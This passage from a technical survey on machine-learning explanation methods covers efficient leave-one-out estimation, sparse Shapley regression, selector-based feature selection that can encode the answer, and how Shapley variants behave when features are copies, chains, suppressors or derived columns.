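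Liaw and colleagues estimate leave-one-out values, meaning the model's output after the removal of one part of the prompt. Deleting each of n parts separately takes n runs. To use fewer, they fade parts out gradually. Each part i has a weight wᵢ that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted), and h(w) is the log-probability of a fixed response. A Taylor expansion around the full prompt writes h as a constant plus linear terms, quadratic terms and so on. Let Tᵣ contain all the coefficients of order r, and let ‖Tᵣ‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The function is stable if, for every B > 0 and every order r,

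‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ,

where α(B) does not grow with the length of the prompt. The main proof uses B = 4, so the limit falls by a factor of four with each order.

Stability allows many small effects. If each of 10,000 parts has a linear coefficient of 0.001, ‖T₁‖ is only 0.1. The algorithm also calculates all the linear terms exactly from a single gradient, so it uses random sampling only for the higher-order terms. It estimates these from derivatives in random directions, then deletes the parts with the least certain estimates one at a time. Stability limits how many parts must be deleted this way, whatever the length of the prompt. It therefore implies a weak form of sparsity, but only for higher-order effects.

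With 99% probability, all n estimates are within an error proportional to ε after

O(min{n, √log(1/ε) / ε})

model calls. For ε = 0.01, the second expression is about 215, up to a constant factor, even for a prompt with a million parts. A direct adaptation of Gunn's method would need on the order of log(n)/ε² calls, ignoring smaller factors. Each call costs more than an ordinary run because it also calculates a gradient and higher derivatives.

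Liaw and colleagues prove that any method that learns about the model only through such calls needs at least this many, up to a constant factor. The proof uses quadratic functions whose leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of a random matrix. Each call gives only the product of the matrix with one or two vectors, so too few calls leave many diagonal entries uncertain. This lower bound does not rule out faster methods that inspect the model's internal workings.

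The constants are large, however. With the settings used in the proof, ε = 0.01 and a 99% chance of success require about 114,000 calls. For prompts with fewer parts than that, the proof doesn't guarantee any saving over deleting every part separately, although the algorithm may need far fewer calls in practice.

In a small experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twelve short texts and a question that could be answered only from the seventh. They evaluated the seventh text exactly, kept it in the prompt and applied their method to the other eleven, with eight random directions in each of 128 trials. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability predicts. The estimates also varied less between trials than those from the adaptation of Gunn's method. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a minimal proof of concept and note that deleting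 each of the twelve texts in turn might have been faster.

Treating the seventh text separately was justified. Suppose one token receives a share a of the weight in an attention head. As the token fades, the head redistributes its weight among the other tokens, and the Taylor coefficients of the head's output are multiplied by a with each order. The fourfold decline in the proof requires a to be at most one quarter, and a text that contains the answer could easily receive more weight than that. Stability also depends on how the analyst fades out a token, and Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that some ways of doing so don't satisfy it.

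### Building sparsity into the Shapley fit

She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, changes the weighted regression behind KernelSHAP to produce a method called Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR). It measures each feature's importance to a model as a whole by minimising

Σ w(A) · [T(v(A)) − Σ γⱼ]²,

where the outer sum runs over all subsets A of the features, the inner sum over the features in A, and w(A) are the usual Shapley weights. At most s of the scores γⱼ may be non-zero, and their squares must add up to 1. T can be any increasing function, which SISR learns from the data.

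The function T handles cases in which contributions add up on a different scale. Suppose v is 3 for one feature, 4 for another and 5 for both together. The Shapley values are 2 and 3. But the squares of v add up, since 9 + 16 = 25, so the contributions are 9 and 16 on a squared scale, or 3 and 4 on the original scale.

SISR alternates between two steps. It finds the best T for the current scores, then updates the scores, keeping the s largest and setting the rest to zero. Unlike the lasso, it does not shrink the remaining scores towards zero.

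The test of SISR used simulated data with three equally important features and set s to 1.5 times the true number. The table shows averages over 100 runs. A similarity of 1 means the estimated scores were exactly proportional to the true ones.

| Noise level | Relevant features found, out of 10 candidates | Similarity | Relevant features found, out of 25 candidates | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
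| 0.001 | 100% | 0.996 | 100% | 0.879 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.979 | 100% | 0.655 |
| 0.2 | 80.7% | 0.662 | 62.0% | 0.521 |

SISR was much better at finding the relevant features than at scoring them. The percentages do not reflect irrelevant features selected by mistake, which the generous limit allows. Choosing four or five features at random would find about 45% of the relevant ones among 10 candidates and 18% among 25.

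In prostate cancer data, ordinary Shapley values ranked seminal vesicle invasion third among eight predictors of tumour volume, with more than 10% of the total importance. SISR gave it almost none. The SISR paper treats this as correct, partly because standard selection methods drop the feature and its p-value in the full regression is 0.6. But these checks measure what a feature adds once all the others are known. They show that the other features can replace this one, while Shapley values are designed to give credit for shared information.

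She also compared different ways of measuring a model's performance. On Boston house prices, replacing the mean squared error with an exponential function of it turned distance to employment centres from a minor feature into a leading one in the ordinary Shapley values, but the SISR scores hardly changed. This follows largely from the design, because T can undo any increasing transformation of v, so the stability does not show that the scores are right. T can also hide real interactions. For example, if features multiply each other's effects, a logarithmic T turns the product into a sum.

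The sparsity limit speeds up fitting but does not reduce the number of model runs, because SISR still needs v for every subset or for a sample of subsets. For a credit dataset with 20 features, She used 1,000 of the roughly one million subsets.

### The structures compared

The table compares these structures with sparsity and few interactions, the assumptions behind ContextCite and SPEX.

| Structure | What it saves | How to check it | What goes wrong if it is false |
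|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Data: scores settle with about 1,000 records in the examples above | Train a classifier to distinguish filled-in records from real ones | Near-copies of a feature get very different scores, however much data there is |
| A known family of distributions | Data: only a limited number of parameters to estimate | Compare its fit on new records with that of a flexible method | Conditional scores stay wrong even with unlimited data |
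| Smoothness (similar records are informative) | Data: no need for exact matches | Vary how similar records must be | Too broad a definition hides dependence between features |
| Locality | Model runs: 4d for d words with immediate neighbours | Widen the neighbourhood and check that the scores add up | Distant features that act together get no credit |
| Few interactions | Model runs: far fewer than there are combinations | Predict the results of new ablations | Scores omit or misattribute many joint effects |
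| Stability | Model runs: the number needed stops growing with prompt length | Estimate the size of successive orders and delete a few parts directly | Estimates miss effects that appear only when a part is almost gone |
| Sparsity | Model runs with ContextCite, but only fitting time with SISR | Allow more non-zero scores and test the fit on new subsets | Many small effects disappear, and replaceable features look irrelevant |
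| Any surrogate model, with a sampling correction | Model runs, if the surrogate is accurate | Compare the surrogate with new model runs | Scores are noisier but still right on average |

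## How methods that must select few features can mislead

Some methods that assume sparsity can mislead even when few features matter. They train two models, usually neural networks. A selector receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. Because the selector uses the whole input, its choice of features can indicate the class to the predictor. The predictor can then be accurate, and the selected features can seem to explain the outcome, even if they are irrelevant.

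### What the training rewards

For an input x with outcome y, let s be the set of selected features and m(x, s) the input with all other features masked. Training maximises the average of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ·|s|,

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the true outcome, |s| is the number of selected features, and λ is the price of each one. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards short lists. After training, the selector explains a new case in a single pass, while LIME and KernelSHAP need many model runs per case. An analyst who wants to explain an existing model instead of the data can train on that model's outputs.

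In 2018, Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced L2X ("learning to explain"), which selects a fixed number of features for every input. In 2019, Jinsung Yoon, James Jordon and Mihaela van der Schaar introduced INVASE, which gives each feature its own probability of selection, so the number selected can vary between inputs. Both methods train the selector and the predictor together.

### A perfect score from one blank pixel

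Suppose half of a set of photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the two top corner pixels are black in every photograph. Joint training can then produce the following solution:

1. The selector receives the full photograph and works out which animal it shows.
2. It selects the top left pixel for a cat and the top right pixel for a dog.
3. The predictor receives one black pixel and ignores its colour, which is always the same.
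4. It answers "cat" if the visible pixel is on the left and "dog" if it is on the right.

Selecting only the blank pixel gives perfect accuracy but a worthless explanation. Selecting 40 pixels around the ears and muzzle might be just as accurate, but the penalty of λ per pixel would lower the score by 39λ, so training favours the blank pixel.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this problem is general. If the features fully determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under joint training never selects more than one feature per input. Larger selections can encode a finely graded probability instead of just a class, since there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 784-pixel image.

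Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. L2X classified 96.0% of the images correctly from one pixel per image. To test whether the pixels themselves were informative, they built a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, which learns to classify images in which each pixel has an independent 50% chance of being visible. These random masks reveal nothing about the digit, so the evaluator can learn only from the pixel values.

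Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks in the same way, so the predictor cannot learn a code from the selector. As a control, they tested BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

| Method | Training | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Together | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Together | 93.1% | 50.3% |
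| BASE-X | Together | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Predictor separate | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. Random masks almost never leave just one pixel visible, so EVAL-X had almost no training on such inputs, but a single background pixel could hardly identify a digit anyway. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, so its low score may reflect poor training more than a code. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because it isolates the effect of separate training.

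Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

### Omitting the feature that decides which others matter

A selection can also mislead by leaving out a relevant feature, even when every feature it lists is relevant. Troponin is a blood protein that indicates heart injury. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain for whom a heart scan best predicts survival if troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin value to choose between the two images and then select only that image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so selecting troponin as well would increase the penalty without improving accuracy.

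They tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 independent features, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others affected the outcome. The eleventh feature therefore mattered in every case. REAL-X always selected it, but L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. INVASE's own predictor was still about as accurate as REAL-X's.

The sparsity assumption was true here, since only three or five of the 11 features mattered in any one case. This failure differs from structural bias, which comes from a false assumption. The methods omitted a relevant feature because their training rewarded the omission, and more data would not remove that reward.

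### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a test that covers both failures. Let x_S be the values of the features in a set S, and let E_S equal 1 if the method selects exactly S. The explanation "encodes" if, for more than a negligible share of cases,

P(y | x_S, E_S = 1) ≠ P(y | x_S).

The method's choice of these features gives information about the outcome that their values do not. In the photograph example, a black top-left pixel leaves the chance of a cat at 50%, but knowing that the method selected that pixel raises it to 100%.

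A second example from the paper uses three fair coins, a, b and c, each with the value 0 or 1. If c = 1, the outcome y equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, y equals b with probability 0.9. Suppose a method shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. A user who sees only that a = 1 should put the probability of y = 1 at 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c = 1) and 0.5 (if c = 0). But among the cases where the method shows that a = 1, the probability is 0.9, because the method's choice of coin depends on c, which the explanation never shows.

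Puli and colleagues showed that EVAL-X can favour such an explanation when the list must be short. They therefore proposed a stricter score, STRIPE-X. It starts with the EVAL-X score, which is the average log-probability of the outcome given the selected values, and subtracts a multiple of the extra information that the selection carries. With the multiple of 20 that they used in their experiments, the coin example gives the following scores, where higher is better:

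| What the method shows | Features shown | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | 1 | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | 1 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | 1 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | 2 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The non-encoding explanation scores best on both measures if the method may show two features, but the encoding explanation has the best EVAL-X score if it may show only one. REAL-X had the same problem when Puli and colleagues gave it images made of four patches, in which colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label, and allowed it to select one patch. It always selected the relevant animal rather than the colour. Separate training prevents the blank-pixel code, but too tight a limit can still make REAL-X leave out a relevant feature.

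Encoding can also occur without a selector network. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and list every word on which it had based its judgment. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and a final sentence either left them in place or told the reader to swap them. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

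Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, proved that a selection leaks no information if and only if its probability depends solely on the values of the selected features. Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by revealing features in steps. The first step follows the same rule for every input, each later step depends only on values already revealed, and every revealed feature stays selected. In the coin example, SUWR could reveal c first and then a or b. This guarantee is stronger than REAL-X's, but the paper leaves open how well the method scales to very many features.

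### Selecting regions of an image

Pixel selection has a further weakness, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, showed that a classifier trained on an evenly spaced grid of pixels does almost as well as one trained on whole images. The grid hides most of each image, but it explains nothing. (This resembles Carter's finding that small sets of pixels can suffice for a classifier.)

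Their method, P2P, divides each image into about 100 regions of similar pixels and selects whole regions. It reveals more of the image until the classifier reaches a set confidence level, usually 99%. The table compares P2P's selections with others of the same average size, which is 40% of the image for COCO-10 and 30% for ImageNet-9. Both datasets contain photographs of everyday objects or animals.

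| Selection | COCO-10 accuracy | Selected pixels on the object | ImageNet-9 accuracy | Selected pixels on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 89.4% | 25% | 94.5% | 39% |
| Evenly spaced pixels | 86.8% | About 25% | 93.9% | About 39% |
| REAL-X | 84.0% | 33% | 89.3% | 56% |
| P2P | 89.5% | 47% | 94.4% | 69% |

Selecting regions rules out the evenly spaced grid, but P2P trains its selector and classifier together, so the choice among 100 regions could still encode the class. Vandenhirtz and Vogt did not test P2P with EVAL-X or STRIPE-X. When they added the highest-ranked pixels to a black image, P2P's original prediction returned quickly, but a classifier that read a code from the regions' positions could also pass this test.

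The location of the selected regions is better evidence. On artificial images with an object pasted into an unrelated scene, 83% of the selected pixels lay on the object, which covered 23% of the image. The selector is therefore unlikely to be using a crude code based on position, though it could still reveal the class through which parts of the object it selects.

### Hiding which features are masked

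Many methods mask a feature by setting it to zero, which lets the predictor detect which features the selector left out. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give the example of a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can pass the temperature to the predictor on cold days and mask it on warm ones, and the predictor can learn that a zero means "warm". The explanation for every warm day then lists no features, even though the data are extremely sparse, with sales depending on temperature alone.

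Ellinson and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever a feature matters only through the range its value falls into. The selector can mask the feature throughout the most common range without losing accuracy. With two equally likely ranges, it can therefore omit the feature half of the time. In artificial data much like those of Jethani and colleagues, one feature switched the others on and off. INVASE selected that feature in about 51% of cases, close to the predicted half, and L2X selected it in about 58%.

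Their method, Hide&Seek, replaces masked features with values drawn at random from other cases, which look like ordinary data. It also blends the two values instead of choosing between them. The predictor receives

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ,

where xⱼ is the real value, x̂ⱼ is the random one, and mⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the selector sets. A feature counts as selected if its weight is above 0.5. Blending makes it possible to train both models together by ordinary gradient methods. Training and explanation took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median success rate of 100% at finding the switch feature.

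Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the weights are all 0 or 1 and the replacement values fit the selected ones. Hide&Seek meets neither condition. A feature with a weight of 0.4 counts as unselected but still passes on part of its value. And because the method draws each replacement value independently, it can produce unrealistic combinations that a predictor might learn to recognise. This did not seem to cause trouble in their tests, where Hide&Seek found the switch feature in at least 99.4% of cases even when all features had a correlation of 0.9. It was less reliable on real credit-card features with artificial outcomes. In the three tasks with a switch feature, it found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

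The argument also assumes that the selected set is fixed, but a selector chooses the set after receiving the input. Suppose an outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability and depends on ten features together, and an eleventh feature is an unrelated coin flip. The selector could keep the coin flip when it matches the outcome and otherwise let the method replace it with a new one. The predictor would then receive a flip that matches the outcome 75% of the time, while the selector would keep only half a feature on average. The experiments give no sign that Hide&Seek learned to encode the outcome this way, but the argument does not rule it out.

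### Checking a short list of features

In the simplest check, which needs only the selector, a user can keep the selected features fixed, change the others to values that could plausibly occur with them, and run the selector again. If the selection changes, it depends on the values of unselected features. By the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues proved, one such case shows that the selector leaks information, but it doesn't show how much.

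A reader can judge how much the leak matters by comparing the accuracy of the method's own predictor with that of a separately trained evaluator. The evaluator must be trained on random masks. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that an evaluator retrained on the method's own masked inputs can learn the code and score well by using it. A large gap between the two accuracies, as with L2X on MNIST, is a clear warning. A small gap does not rule out a problem, because INVASE lost only about two to five percentage points under EVAL-X on the datasets where it usually omitted the switch feature.

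Even a high score from a separate evaluator can mislead. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that takes a model's prediction for a film review and picks ten words or word fragments from the review that are typical of the predicted label. EVAL-X classified 83.7% of the reviews correctly from these words, although the method used nothing from the model except its predictions. A score like STRIPE-X addresses this problem more directly by measuring what the selection itself reveals, but it relies on estimated probabilities that may be wrong.

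A reader should also ask what happens when the method may select more features. If a new feature then appears in nearly every explanation, the earlier limit may have hidden a switch, a feature that turns others on and off. For images, the method can be compared with an evenly spaced grid of the same number of pixels. If it is no more accurate than the grid, its accuracy is not evidence that the chosen pixels matter. Developers can also create an artificial outcome from real features, including a switch, as Ellinson and colleagues did with the credit-card data. They then know which features matter in each case and can count how many the method misses.

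## How explanations change with the dependence between features

When features depend on one another, hiding one of them does not hide all of its information, because the others may partly reveal it. Three common ways of scoring a feature deal with this differently, and each answers a different question:

- Marginal Shapley values, which ignore the dependence, describe how the model's output responds when someone changes a feature in the input.
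- Conditional Shapley values, which take the dependence into account, describe how much a feature's value reveals about the output, whether or not the model uses that feature.
- Leave-one-out scores hide a single feature, predict it from all the others and record how the output changes. They describe what the feature adds to the rest.

If the features are independent and the model is a sum of separate effects, all three give the same scores. If the features are dependent, the three can differ even in which features get nonzero scores. The small examples below use features with mean zero, so the average output is also zero.

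### Exact copies

Suppose a model computes f = 10x₁, the second feature x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 1 in the case to be explained. The prediction is 10.

The marginal Shapley values are (10, 0), because only a change in x₁ changes the output. The conditional values are (5, 5), because either feature determines the prediction, so whichever is added first contributes 10 and the other contributes nothing. The leave-one-out scores are (0, 0), because the remaining copy always determines the missing one.

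An engineer needs the first answer to find out which column the model uses, and a researcher needs the second to find out which measurements carry the information. The third helps someone who wants to save the cost of a measurement, but the two zeros do not mean that both measurements can be dropped.

The model therefore has a unique one-feature explanation, since it uses x₁, but a one-feature explanation of the data is arbitrary, since x₂ would work equally well. Which copy a trained model uses may also be arbitrary, as in the earlier example of one price in two currencies.

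Researchers disagree about whether a feature that the model ignores should receive any credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls this the "indirect influence debate". Some researchers want such credit because it can expose a proxy, as when a lender's model ignores race but uses postcodes that reveal it. Others, including Merrick and Taly, consider this credit paradoxical and prefer marginal values, which are always zero for a feature that cannot change the output.

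The practical difference can be large even for a very sparse model. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a lasso to their diabetes data, and it kept only three of the ten features. The other seven still had nonzero conditional Shapley values, which made the explanation dense. Some of the attribution to these seven features may come from the estimation method, which matches patients on their exact measurements. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model is sensitive to a feature it never uses.

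Adding a copy of one feature can also change the scores of the others, as Kumar and colleagues prove in general. Suppose f = x_A·x_B, where the two features are independent and both are 1 in this case. Knowing only one of them gives no information about the output, so each has a conditional Shapley value of 1/2. Now add a column C that copies B. Feature A completes the product whenever it comes after B or C, which happens in two thirds of the orders in which the features can be added. Its score therefore rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. B and its copy together now get 1/3, where B alone got 1/2, although every prediction is the same.

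Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results if only one counts a perfect proxy as a separate feature. Scoring B and C as a single group restores the original equal split, but the analyst first has to notice that they belong together.

### A chain of causes

In the chain described earlier, where each variable is the previous one plus noise, X₁ and X₂ have positive Shapley values although X₃ alone is enough to predict Y. The table shows how much each feature adds to the explained variation in Y, for every order in which the features can be added, when all noise variances equal one.

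| Order | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MinShap, Zheng and Raskutti's method, scores a feature by its minimum contribution across all orders instead of its average. A feature then gets a positive score only if it adds something in every order, and here only X₃ does. This is the right answer for someone who wants the smallest set that predicts Y, which is unique in a chain.

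The minimum correctly identifies redundant features if a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition called null monotonicity. Zheng and Raskutti apply the method to data in which the outcome causes none of the features and the causal diagram accounts for every independence between variables. If the features include all direct causes of the outcome, each direct cause adds information no matter what else is known, and any other feature adds nothing once all the direct causes are known.

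The condition also saves computation. If a feature adds nothing to the features before it in one order, the analyst can skip every order that places it after those features and others. With real data, the contributions are only estimates, so Zheng and Raskutti also connect MinShap to tests that use a feature's largest p-value. These tests select a feature only if it contributes significantly to every set tried.

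MinShap does not solve the problem of copies. Each copy adds nothing once the other is included, so both have a minimum of zero, and the method would select neither even if the outcome depended entirely on the information they share. Zheng and Raskutti's definition of the right answer assumes a single smallest predictive set, which rules out this case. Near-copies cause a milder problem, because their smallest contributions are positive but may be too small to detect.

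### A feature that only removes noise

Let Z and D be independent standard normal variables. The outcome is y = Z, and the two features are x₁ = Z + D and x₂ = D. The model f = x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly. The feature x₂ is independent of y, but without it the best prediction is x₁/2, which leaves half of the variance in y unexplained. Such a feature is called a suppressor.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, in a population where normal blood pressure rises with age. A model can then use age to work out whether a patient's blood pressure is unusually high, although age does not predict the disease.

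For a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the prediction is 2. The marginal Shapley values are (2, 0), since x₂ is at its average. The expected output given only x₁ = 2 is 1, because Z and D are equally likely sources of the 2. The expected output given only x₂ = 0 is 0. Feature x₁ therefore adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, while x₂ adds 0 or 1. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional Shapley values of (1.5, 0.5).

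Marginal values can also give credit to suppressors. For a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the marginal values are (2, −1) and the conditional values are (1, 0), so this time only the marginal method credits the suppressor, x₂. Across all cases, the standard deviation of the suppressor's value is 1 under the marginal method and about 0.35 under the conditional method. Both methods usually give it some credit, but the marginal method gives it more.

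Haufe and colleagues argue that this makes such scores unsuitable for most of their usual purposes. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may rate a feature as important only if the feature, taken alone, is statistically associated with the outcome. They list 11 methods that violate it, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived many of these results mathematically.

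Even in a sparse model, a non-zero coefficient does not show that a feature is related to the outcome. In the example, the best linear model is unique and needs both features, although the suppressor x₂ is unrelated to the outcome. Ablation does not reveal this either. Removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, so its high score would pass a test that removes high-scoring features.

The distinction matters when x₂ is a protected attribute such as sex. The model f uses x₂ to remove the influence of x₂ from x₁, so its output equals Z, which is independent of x₂. An auditor who sees a high score for sex might still conclude that the model discriminates. Following a recommendation to change x₂ would alter the model's output without affecting the real outcome.

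Haufe, Wilming and their collaborators have also built benchmarks in which the informative features are known. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses a linear problem, and *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends the approach to non-linear image problems. Other benchmarks add artificial lesions to brain scans or balance the genders in a collection of texts. According to Haufe and colleagues, such research has found that popular methods consistently give importance to suppressors. They acknowledge that no benchmark can cover all realistic situations, but one counterexample is enough to show that a method can fail.

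One remedy, called Pattern, is to relate the model's output to each feature separately. In the example, the covariance with the output is 1 for x₁ and 0 for the suppressor x₂, so x₂ gets no credit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this approach to single predictions of non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear surrogate near the input being explained, for instance with LIME or KernelSHAP. It then converts the surrogate's weights into a description of how the features vary with the output. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods and gave credit to fewer uninformative features.

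One reply to this critique, suggested by the indirect influence debate, is that changing x₂ alone does change the output of f, so a score of zero would be a false description of the model. Haufe and colleagues accept that explanations can serve different purposes, but consider a description of the model alone insufficient. Users typically then draw conclusions about the data, such as which features to study or change, and those conclusions require more than the model's formula.

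The association property is also too strict for some problems. In John and colleagues' example, X₁ and X₂ together determine Y but neither is associated with Y on its own, so a method that satisfies the property would have to rate both as unimportant. The property correctly identifies suppressors in the linear example, but it cannot distinguish them from features that matter only in combination.

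The smallest set that predicts y perfectly is unique and contains both features, but someone who takes this short list to mean "features related to y" will be wrong about x₂. MinShap has the opposite problem. The suppressor, x₂, adds nothing when it comes first, so its minimum contribution is zero, but dropping it would lose half of the explained variation. Null monotonicity fails because x₂ adds nothing to the empty set but much to x₁.

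### Features computed from other features

Data tables often contain columns that follow from other columns. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a model that rejects a 35-year-old loan applicant. Its inputs are age, life stage ("young", "middle" or "older"), employment and total transactions. Age determines life stage, but KernelSHAP ignores this. When it fills in missing features from another applicant's record, it can produce a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". KernelSHAP ranked life stage as the most important feature, with a score of 0.23.

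RelShap collects rules from the database, the query that produced the table, and the data themselves. It allows only combinations that obey these rules. Fixing the age at 35 also fixes the life stage at "middle". The score for life stage fell to exactly zero, and age became the top feature. Both calculations used every subset and every available record, so sampling did not cause the difference.

The rules also reduce the number of model runs. If a subset includes age, adding life stage does not change its value. One such rule removes a quarter of the subsets without changing RelShap's scores.

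However, a high score for life stage is not always a mistake. Suppose x₁ is age in decades above or below the average, and takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. Life stage x₂ is −1 for the two younger groups and 1 for the two older ones, and the model computes f = 2x₂. For someone in the oldest group, the prediction is 2. The marginal values are 0 for age and 2 for life stage, which correctly describe a model that uses only life stage. Under RelShap's rule, each feature gets 1 because either one alone determines the output. Lee and colleagues note that the zero in the loan example does not generalise.

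In this example, a one-feature explanation of the data is arbitrary, as it is when the features are copies. But if the model used exact age, with f = x₁, life stage would only partly determine the output. The leave-one-out scores for the same person would be (1, 0), and age would be the only one-feature explanation.

Lee and colleagues report that in tests with a known dominant feature, RelShap identified that feature, while KernelSHAP, ManifoldShap and a conditional method did not. But the result depends on good rules. A column with a different value in every row automatically determines all the others, and exact transaction totals could easily have this property. Users can inspect the rules and choose which to apply.

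An optional mode traces each value back to its source records. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so fixing the age also fixes employment and transactions. The risk is that age then gets credit for the whole record, much as in the earlier examples of exact matching.

### Letting causes come first

An analyst who knows that one feature causes another can use this to divide the credit between them. Asymmetric Shapley values, introduced by Frye and colleagues, average only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. A cause then gets all the credit for the information it shares with its effects, which get credit only for what they add.

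van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply this to cancer prognosis. Researchers often judge the importance of genes by adding them to a model that already includes clinical variables such as tumour stage. The improvement is often disappointingly small, which can suggest that genes hardly matter. But genes may affect survival by influencing the tumour's stage, and in that case the stage already carries part of their effect.

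Suppose the features are the genes G, the disease stage D and a confounder C such as age. If G must come before D, three of the six possible orders are allowed: GDC, GCD and CGD. The stage follows only the genes in the first order and both other features in the other two. Because it always comes after the genes, it receives no credit for information they have already supplied.

The choice of orders can change which feature appears more important. In a simulation with four features, the ordinary Shapley values made the genetic feature half as important as disease stage, while the asymmetric values made it twice as important. Both used the same data and model, so the second ranking can be no better supported than the assumed causal direction. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation.

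Van de Wiel and colleagues use real data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer and treat thousands of gene measurements as one group. This keeps the number of orders small and avoids dividing credit between interchangeable genes. The result indicates how much the genes matter together, but not which few a doctor should look at.

The next table compares the patterns, using the same models and cases as above. For the chain, the model is f = x₃ and the case is (1, 2, 3), which gives the same conditional values as the earlier calculation for explained variation. Scores appear in the order x₁, x₂, x₃.

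| | Copies | Chain | Suppressor | Derived feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | x₂ = x₁ | Each feature is the previous one plus noise | x₁ = y + x₂ | x₂ is the sign of x₁ |
| Model | 10x₁ | x₃ | x₁ − x₂ | 2x₂ |
| Case | (1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Marginal Shapley | (10, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Conditional Shapley | (5, 5) | (0.33, 0.83, 1.83) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
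| Leave one out | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Smallest contribution (MinShap's rule) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Causes first (asymmetric) | (10, 0) if x₁ is the original | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| A short explanation is | Unique for the model, arbitrary for the data | Unique for prediction (x₃) | Misleading if read as a list of features related to y | Unique for the model, arbitrary for the data |

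In the chain, the asymmetric values are equal because each step adds one unit to the prediction. They describe how the process unfolded, and a list containing only x₃ would leave out two thirds of it.

The suppressor x₂ has an asymmetric value of zero in every case. Because it is a cause of x₁, it always comes first in the order, and on its own it carries no information about the output. But an analyst who did not know the causal direction could not have chosen this order.

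### Running a model on impossible inputs

The marginal values in the table are exact because each model is a formula that applies to any input. A trained model differs because it has learned only from combinations of feature values that occur in the data.

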